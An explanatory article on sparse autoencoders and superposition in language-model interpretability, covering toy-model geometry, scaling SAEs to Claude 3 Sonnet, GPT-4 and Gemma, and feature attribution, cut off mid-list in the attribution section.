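# Dictionary learning on large language models: which findings from toy and one-layer models held up

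## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning breaks a language model's internal activity into many simple components, only a few of which are active at any moment. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its output. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal state from a few components. Many of these components match something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge.

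Researchers at Anthropic argued for the method in 2022 and 2023, first using toy networks with artificial data and then a one-layer language model. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind to the open Gemma family, all far larger models. The small studies had raised fairly definite expectations about what such dictionaries would contain, and researchers could now check those expectations in large models.

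### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the network, it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the token's activation at that point. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In these layers, an attention part moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes each token's vector through a row of neurons that each output a single number. The obvious way to interpret the network would be to note which texts make each neuron fire.

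Most neurons are hard to interpret as representing a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that fires on a single concept is called monosemantic. Vision networks also have polysemantic neurons. One in the image model Inception v1 fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Adam Jermyn, a co-author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, scored a sample of neurons and dictionary components on how interpretable they were, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis about what it represented.

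A network can also represent a concept that is hard to find in individual neurons. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the small model's training tokens, but the model handles it. When Bricken and colleagues looked through the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron, they found Arabic only once, for a single neuron. The information was in a combination of neurons, 27 of which had a coefficient of at least 0.1.

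### Linear representations and superposition

Interpretability researchers want to find features, which are properties of the input or task that a model represents, such as "this text is in Hebrew". A stricter definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered "any function of the input" too broad and "any property humans understand" too narrow, since a network might discover something useful that people do not yet understand. They provisionally defined features as properties that would each reliably get their own neuron in a large enough network, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

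Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, and their directions are $\mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{w}_2, \dots$, the activation is simply the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{w}_1 + a_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots$$

A feature may depend on the text in a complicated way, but the step from the feature to the vector has to be linear. The best-known evidence for this linearity comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that because most of the computation in a neural network consists of linear maps, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. Other encodings are possible, but the network needs several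 layers to decode them.

The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles may deviate slightly, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored this way interfere, so when one is active, others look slightly active as well. Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two of them seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear functions can filter out weak noise. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

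If real models also represent more features than they have neurons, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable. But it is uncertain whether they do. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still presents superposition as a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity.

Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Anthropic's researchers tried to build models without it by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the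 token after A with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This persuaded the group to decompose ordinary language models after training instead of trying to design readable ones.

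### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both hypotheses hold, every activation is a sum of a few directions out of a long list, and the researcher knows neither the list nor the amounts. Recovering them is the problem of sparse dictionary learning. An SAE tackles it with two layers. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ components, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, the encoder computes how active each component is:

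$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the decoder direction of one component, the vector that the component adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over the data:

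$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the activities, and it pushes the autoencoder to use few components at a time. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Without a constraint like this, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

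Anthropic's papers call the units that an SAE learns "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls them "latents", which distinguishes them from the features they are meant to match. The distinction matters because researchers often dispute whether a given latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

In an example small enough to work by hand, each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three latents. The decoder directions are 120 degrees apart, at $(1,\,0)$, $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The encoder uses the same three vectors as its weights, and all offsets are zero. The input is the activation $\mathbf{x}=(2,\,0.1)$.

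1. The encoder multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ with each of the three vectors and gets 2, −0.91 and −1.09.
2. ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves $\mathbf{f}=(2,\,0,\,0)$. One latent out of three is active.
3. The decoder returns $2\times(1,\,0)=(2,\,0)$, and the squared error is $0.1^2=0.01$.
4. With $\lambda=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.2\times 2=0.41$.

Setting the first latent to about 2.06 and the second to about 0.12 reconstructs $(2,\,0.1)$ exactly, but the activities then sum to 2.17 and the loss rises to 0.43. With a penalty ten times weaker, this exact reconstruction has the lower loss. So $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the SAE loses in exchange for using fewer latents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later replaced the L1 penalty with other ways of enforcing sparsity.

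The example also shows why sparsity is necessary. Infinitely many combinations of the three latents would fit the two numbers, and requiring that few latents be active narrows the choice. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, but mathematicians have developed approximate methods more powerful than an SAE. Bricken and colleagues tried several of them but chose the SAE because it can handle billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure from the activations that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly what the model can.

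The SAE is trained only on activations, with no information about how the rest of the model uses them, so testing a latent's effect on the model's output provides an independent check. If switching off an "Arabic script" latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, as Bricken and colleagues found, the latent reflects more than a pattern in the data.

### From one layer to production models

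The 2023 study used a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered this about the simplest language model that was not yet well understood, since earlier work had already analysed one-layer models without an MLP. A small model also probably has fewer features, so a small dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover them all. The model itself takes little compute to train, so they could train it for very long, on 100 billion tokens, which they hoped would give cleaner representations. In a one-layer model, the MLP output also affects the next-token scores almost linearly, so they could calculate directly which tokens each latent makes more or less likely.

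Towards Monosemanticity warns that this nearly linear path to the output makes the model's features more likely to be linear in the first place, so it is less certain that the results carry over to deeper models. In a one-layer model, nothing after the MLP could decode a more complicated representation, while a deep model has many further layers that could. The paper finds some reassurance in other researchers' earlier discovery of interpretable linear features in a six-layer model, but that model is still much smaller than commercial models.

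Cost was the other worry. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model under study. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They wrote that the method might fail on large models either for engineering reasons or because large models work differently.

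They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream in the middle of the model. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The largest dictionary has 33,554,432 latents, 256 times as many as the largest one-layer dictionary. That paper appeared in May 2024, and in June Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

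Both models are proprietary, and both studies looked at a single layer of the large model. For Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released that August, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, and covered every layer of the two smaller versions. The work used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the coverage to every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the suite has over 1 trillion parameters in total and required about 110 petabytes of storage.

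| Study | Model | Site | Latents per dictionary | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP layer, 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion activations from the Pile, a public text collection |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Text only |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, 5/6 of the way through | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
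| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Attention, MLP and residual stream in every layer of 2B and 9B; residual stream in three layers of 27B | About 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Attention, MLP and residual stream in every layer | About 16,000 to 1 million | Text like that used to train Gemma 3; chat data for the chat versions |

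Google has published dictionaries for its open Gemma models, but a search found none for Gemini, its commercial model. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation page offers one suite for Gemma 2 and one for Gemma 3, so findings from Gemma Scope concern open models of at most 27 billion parameters.

Among dictionaries for commercial models from 2025 or 2026, the largest that the same search found is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). *Paper of the Day*, a blogger's reading notes on that study, puts the dictionary's size at about 30 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary is similar in size, at 34 million latents, but different in kind. The Haiku dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes as standing in for the model's MLP layers and imitating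 their computation. Its latents are spread across the network's layers, whereas the Sonnet dictionary's latents are all at one site.

Most of the other recent dictionaries are for open models. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse latents, lists some for Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Llama and Olmo. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it hopes others will find the new suite useful.

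## How features share space: toy-model predictions and measurements in real models

Nearly all of these dictionaries have far more latents than the activations have dimensions. This assumes that the model uses superposition, so its features' directions have to share space. Elhage and colleagues studied this sharing in networks small enough to draw, and found arrangements so regular that similar ones in a language model would have helped greatly in understanding it.

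### When superposition pays

The input to the toy model is a list of $n$ numbers, $\mathbf{x}$, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is absent with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers, then tries to recover the input from it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

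Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned offsets. Training reduces the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

Because the data are artificial, the researchers know every feature and can read its direction from $W$, which nobody can do for a language model.

Without the ReLU, the network never learns more than $m$ features. Its loss then behaves like

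$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Once every dimension is in use, an extra feature adds at least as much interference as benefit. The ReLU changes this balance by setting negative outputs to zero. If only one feature is present and its direction has a negative overlap with another's, the ReLU removes the interference completely.

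The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store only one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, with $W=[1,-1]$. Let $p=1-S$ be the probability that a feature is present.

- If the network ignores a feature, its best constant guess leaves an error equal to the feature's variance, $p/3-p^2/4$.
- If it uses opposite directions and no offset, it makes errors only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, and the average error is $p^2/3$.

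The error from sharing equals the error from ignoring a feature at $p=4/7$, so sharing is better when each feature is present less than about 57% of the time. At $p=0.1$, ignoring a feature gives an error of 0.031 and sharing gives 0.003. Superposition works better for rare features because the error from sharing shrinks with the square of $p$, while the error from ignoring a feature shrinks only roughly in proportion to $p$.

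Elhage and colleagues trained ten such networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, then mapped whether the second feature was missing, shared the dimension or had it to itself. The regions on the map had sharp borders, as their calculation of the losses predicted. They call this a phase change because the best arrangement jumps from one solution to another where the losses cross.

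### Pentagons and other regular shapes

With five equally important, sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees, so for directions of length 1 the overlaps are $\cos 72° = 0.31$ and $\cos 144° = -0.81$. If feature 1 alone is present at full strength, $W^{T}W\mathbf{x}$ is

$$(1,\;0.31,\;-0.81,\;-0.81,\;0.31)$$

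The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero. The network learns a slightly negative offset to suppress the two values of 0.31, and makes the directions a little longer to compensate for the offset.

If features 1 and 3 are present together, the arrangement fails. Before any offset, the output is about $(0.19,\;0.62,\;0.19,\;0,\;0)$, which is largest for feature 2, even though that feature is absent. The pentagon is therefore worthwhile only when such pairs are rare.

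To measure how much space a feature has, Elhage and colleagues calculate its dimensionality. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, the formula is

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j\|W_j\|^2\cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself, at an angle of zero. The numerator is how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator is roughly how many features share its direction. For each corner of the pentagon,

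$$D=\frac{1}{1+2(0.31)^2+2(0.81)^2}=\frac{1}{2.5}=\frac{2}{5}$$

The five features together use $5\times 2/5=2$ dimensions, which is all there are.

In a larger network, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, one might expect the dimensionalities to vary smoothly as the features become sparser. Instead they cluster at a few fractions, each belonging to a particular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
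|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network divides its 30 dimensions into small subspaces at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own subspace. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this. Under the conditions of its theorem, the features in each subspace form a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers every direction in the subspace equally. A feature's dimensionality is then its squared length divided by a constant for that subspace, which is 5/2 for the pentagon.

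Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly peculiar to their model. The geometry depends on the features being alike. When they made one feature of the pentagon rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature left out.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested features that always occur together, as fur and ears might in pictures of animals. The network placed these at right angles when it had room. With less room it put them side by side, and with less still it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

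### Neighbourhoods in real dictionaries

In the one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues found that latents for similar contexts formed tight clusters, with small angles between their decoder directions. They concluded that superposition in real models is denser and more structured than in the toy model.

The proposed explanation is that related features are correlated and also have similar effects on the output. For instance, a model may have several features that fire on full stops in different kinds of text. All of them should raise the probability of a token that starts with a space and a capital letter, so it makes sense for them to have similar directions. The toy model's features had no such shared effect. Also, when its features were correlated, this applied only to whether they were present, and their strengths varied independently.

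Dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet show the same clustering on a larger scale. For individual latents, Templeton and colleagues listed the others with the most similar decoder directions, measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them). Near a latent for immunology, a group for weakened immune systems gradually merges into groups for particular diseases and immune responses. Latents for antibodies and vaccines lie in another direction, and those for legal and social immunity form a separate group some distance away.

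The groups around an "inner conflict" latent are less distinct, but latents for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and further from those for reluctance and guilt. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite lie further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye lie further still. Distance between decoder directions thus roughly tracks distance in meaning, though the detailed evidence comes from three neighbourhoods that the researchers picked.

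In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested the pattern statistically on a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and grouped latents that tended to fire within the same 256 tokens, then separately grouped the latents by direction alone. The two groupings agreed better than chance by 954 standard deviations. A simple classifier also predicted a latent's firing group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions. With so many latents, even moderate agreement would be many standard deviations from chance, so these figures rule out coincidence but do not measure how closely direction follows use. The clearest division separated mathematics and code from English text.

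The same study looked for finer regularities, such as parallelograms in which the step from Austria to Vienna equals the step from Switzerland to Bern. The first search, among the latents, found mostly noise. Li and colleagues then examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with a known relation and found that irrelevant properties distorted the parallelograms. One was word length, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The parallelograms became clearer after they removed the directions for these properties, using a statistical method that compares variation between relations with variation within them. The structure therefore exists in the activations, but a researcher has to know which relations to look for.

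The toy model arranges features in regular polytopes, shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note that studies of real language models have instead found clusters of related features and ordered circles, such as the months of the year. Some earlier work did find that the members of a category form polytopes, but Prieto and colleagues point out that these differ from the toy model's regular ones.

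In a real model, researchers see the directions of latents and have to assume that these match the features, which weakens the comparison with toy models. Some of the crowding may come from the dictionaries rather than the model. A larger dictionary often splits one latent from a smaller dictionary into several similar ones (feature splitting), and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs cover a curved feature with many partly redundant latents.

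### Toy models with realistic correlations

Prieto and colleagues tested whether correlations alone could produce clusters and circles by replacing the toy network's artificial data with text from Wikipedia. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of text, and the network must compress this list into as few as 200 dimensions and then reconstruct it. The features are still known exactly, but they now occur together as they do in real writing.

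In the original toy model, overlap between features was something to minimise or filter out, but it can help when features tend to occur together. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same text, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one correctly raises the output for the other. When all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

The effect is strong for words about the Beatles. The network barely recovers "Beatles" when that word is its only input. The surrounding words improve the result in 81% of the test texts that contain it. The ReLU still prevents the network from adding "Beatles" to similar texts where the word is missing.

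The network also reproduced both structures seen in language models. Words clustered by meaning, and the months formed a circle, because January appears in texts with February and December more often than with August. The clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but returned with weight decay, a standard training setting that keeps weights small.

Prieto and colleagues explain this by the total squared length of the directions. Filtering out interference requires directions of length about 1, so the total grows with the number of features. An arrangement that follows the correlations needs a total of only about $m$, the number of dimensions. Weight decay penalises large totals, so it favours the second arrangement. Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, so it probably has the same effect in them.

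Regular shapes and clusters may therefore be two outcomes of the same process. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. This also fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that correlated features moved side by side when space was short. Their features were correlated only in small sets, though, so the data had no broad pattern for the network to use.

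Bricken and colleagues explained clustering by features' shared effects on the next token. The word-count network forms clusters even though it only rebuilds its input and does not predict the next token, so these shared effects are not necessary for clustering, although they may strengthen it in a language model.

A list of words is still much simpler than what a language model represents, and Prieto and colleagues have no full theory of when each arrangement arises. Not all circles come from correlations. Networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock) form circles because they compute with the sine and cosine of an angle, even though no two inputs are correlated. For concepts arranged in a hierarchy, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also attributes the geometry to word co-occurrence.

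### Overlap and model width

The more basic prediction, that models have more features than dimensions, does not depend on any particular shape. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this prediction on open language models and used it to explain why wider models have lower loss.

One study used a version of the toy model in which some features are much more frequent than others, and varied the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, and its loss comes from those it leaves out. How fast the loss falls as the width $m$ grows then depends on the feature frequencies. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$.

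With strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from overlaps. When very many unit vectors share $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two cannot be much below $1/\sqrt{m}$. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies, unless they are very uneven. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction between partial representation, where the network stores more than $m$ features but still drops some, and full representation, where it stores them all.

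Liu and colleagues then examined four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took the feature's direction to be the token's row in the language model head, the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the models' loss that depends on size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. For the Chinchilla models, a series used to study scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the width halves this part of the loss.

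For tokens, this is good evidence of superposition, because the models fit a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions without simply dropping the rare ones. At a width of $m = 4{,}096$, a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{m}$ is about 0.016, so each direction interferes slightly with thousands of others, whereas each corner of the pentagon interferes strongly with four. But random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the measurement does not show that training arranged the tokens in any special way.

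The link to loss is less certain. A model's attention and MLP layers also affect its loss, and the measured exponent fits the theory only if their part of the loss shrinks with model size at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues argue that it should in well-proportioned models, but they did not measure that part separately, and they acknowledge that they have not solved the toy model rigorously.

Tokens are only the most obvious features. The evidence for concepts inside a model comes from dictionaries, whose size the researcher chooses. According to a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), SAEs have recovered millions of distinct features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million latents that fire. Even if 99% of them were duplicates, 120,000 would remain. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but widths are usually in the thousands,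 so the model has more features than dimensions unless most of those 120,000 latents are artefacts of the method.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Building a model without superposition does not guarantee neurons that people can read directly, as the four-feature example showed. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that such a model might have readable neurons, but this expectation failed before anyone had trained a large dictionary. With only one on-off neuron, the model has a lower loss if the neuron fires on A and B than if it fires on A alone, because a neuron that fires half the time carries more information than one that fires a quarter of the time.

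The result depends on the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Under squared error, the advantage of firing on both A and B disappears. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model has zero error a quarter of the time. Otherwise it assigns one third to each of three tokens, for a squared error of $(2/3)^2+2(1/3)^2=2/3$, so the average is $\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=\tfrac12$. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model assigns one half to each of two tokens, and the error is again $\tfrac12$. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAEs train on squared error, so their latents are not under the same pressure to combine unrelated features.

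The example also assumes that neurons are scarce. With one neuron for each of the four features, the model would predict every token correctly and would gain nothing from combining features in a neuron. The example therefore doesn't show whether a wide enough network under some other constraint would have readable neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried such a constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they removed every part of the model that the task did not need. What remained was about 16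 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The researchers could follow all nine connections in the mechanism.

Even so, only some of the units Gao and colleagues examined were monosemantic across all the training data. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. They consider two explanations. A little superposition among a few units may be inherently useful, or the models may be too narrow, with widths in the thousands, whereas SAEs have millions of latents. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made it easier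 to interpret, which fits the second explanation but does not exclude the first.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best commercial systems.

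## From one MLP layer to the residual stream of a deep model

Commercial models are not weight-sparse, so researchers still have to decompose their activations after training and decide which activations to decompose. There was little to decide in the one-layer model, because it has a single MLP layer and almost nothing happens between that layer and the output. In the middle of a deep model, many attention and MLP layers lie between a latent and the next token.

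### Reading a latent's effect from the weights

In the one-layer model, the MLP's output enters the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the result, and the unembedding matrix (the language model head) turns it into next-token scores, called logits. Every step up to the logits is linear except the normalisation, so Bricken and colleagues could estimate a latent's effect on all the logits by multiplying matrices:

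$$\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $W_{\text{down}}$ holds the MLP's output weights and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the unembedding matrix. To approximate the normalisation, $\pi$ subtracts the mean and $L$ rescales each coordinate by a fixed amount. The result is one logit weight per token. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the researchers shifted each latent's weights to have a median of zero.

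For the Arabic-script latent, most logit weights lie near zero, but a small separate group lies far above zero. The tokens in this group are Arabic characters and pieces of them. The calculation uses only weights, so the researchers could test its prediction on text.

Bricken and colleagues saw three ways the prediction could overstate the latent's effect. The effect might be too small to matter, the latent might fire only where other latents already make Arabic tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of the normalisation might be poor. But switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which suggests none of these was a serious problem. The only tokens the model predicted better with the latent off were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

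In a deep model, a researcher can still multiply a decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, but the product captures only the latent's direct effect on the output. Later layers also respond to the latent, and their response depends on the rest of the text, so a fixed list of logit weights can't describe the latent's full effect. For example, a latent for the basketball player Kobe Bryant might make "Sacramento" more likely when the question is about a state capital and "Boston" more likely when it is about a rival team.

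In the one-layer model, it also made sense to focus mostly on a latent's strongest activations, because the latent's effect is linear and so grows with its activation. Bricken and colleagues had only heuristic arguments that this still holds in deeper models.

### Choosing a layer

Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for training their dictionaries on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet:

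- The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, which makes the SAE cheaper. An SAE with $n$ inputs and $m$ latents has about $2nm$ weights, and MLP layers are commonly about four times as wide as the residual stream.
- The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so it should suffer less when the model spreads a feature over several of them.
- They expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features, since early layers are close to the input and late layers are close to the output.

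The third reason was an expectation from earlier work, not a result of comparing dictionaries for different layers of Sonnet. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI chose a later point, 5/6 of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted a layer that should contain many features but is not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

A single layer shows only part of the computation. For some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found latents that described only the input or the upcoming output, with no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that most of the computation for these prompts happens before or after the middle layer. In preliminary tests, dictionaries at earlier and later layers revealed intermediate steps of other computations.

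Google DeepMind released dictionaries for three sites in every layer of Gemma 3, so users can choose which site to use. It offers a wider range of dictionary sizes at four depths, from 25% to 85% of the way through each model.

Dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs decompose what one layer adds to the residual stream, while those for the residual stream itself decompose everything that has accumulated so far. Reconstruction errors also tend to do more harm in the residual stream, because all later layers take their input from it. One layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large relative error in that output changes the stream little.

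### Whether latents copy neurons

To a first approximation, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. But every earlier MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so the move to the residual stream raised the concern that a latent might just track the activity of one earlier neuron. In that case, researchers could have looked at the neuron without a dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of latents from the 1M dictionary and correlated each one's activity with that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A correlation of 0.3 means a linear prediction from the neuron would account for only 9% of the variation in the latent's activity. They also compared the texts that activated some of the latents with the texts that activated their best-matching neurons,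 and found almost no resemblance in content.

This agrees with the one-layer study, where the neuron closest to the Arabic-script latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In both studies, a latent could still follow a small group of neurons, and superposition predicts that a feature will involve several. Templeton and colleagues separately used automated scoring to test whether latents are easier to interpret than neurons.

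### Attribution and ablation

Without reliable logit weights, researchers have to measure a latent's effect on particular prompts. One of Templeton and colleagues' examples is "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". To answer, the model has to connect Bryant to California and California to its capital. The researchers compared "Sacramento" with "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals.

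They estimated each latent's contribution by attribution:

1. Run the prompt and use the SAE to find which latents are active at each token, and how strongly.
2. Take the difference between the logits for "Sacramento" and "Albany".
3. Calculate the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of this difference, which gives its rate of change as each coordinate of the middle-layer activation changes slightly.
4. For each active latent, multiply its activity $f_i$ by the dot product of the gradient with its decoder direction, which gives $f_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$.

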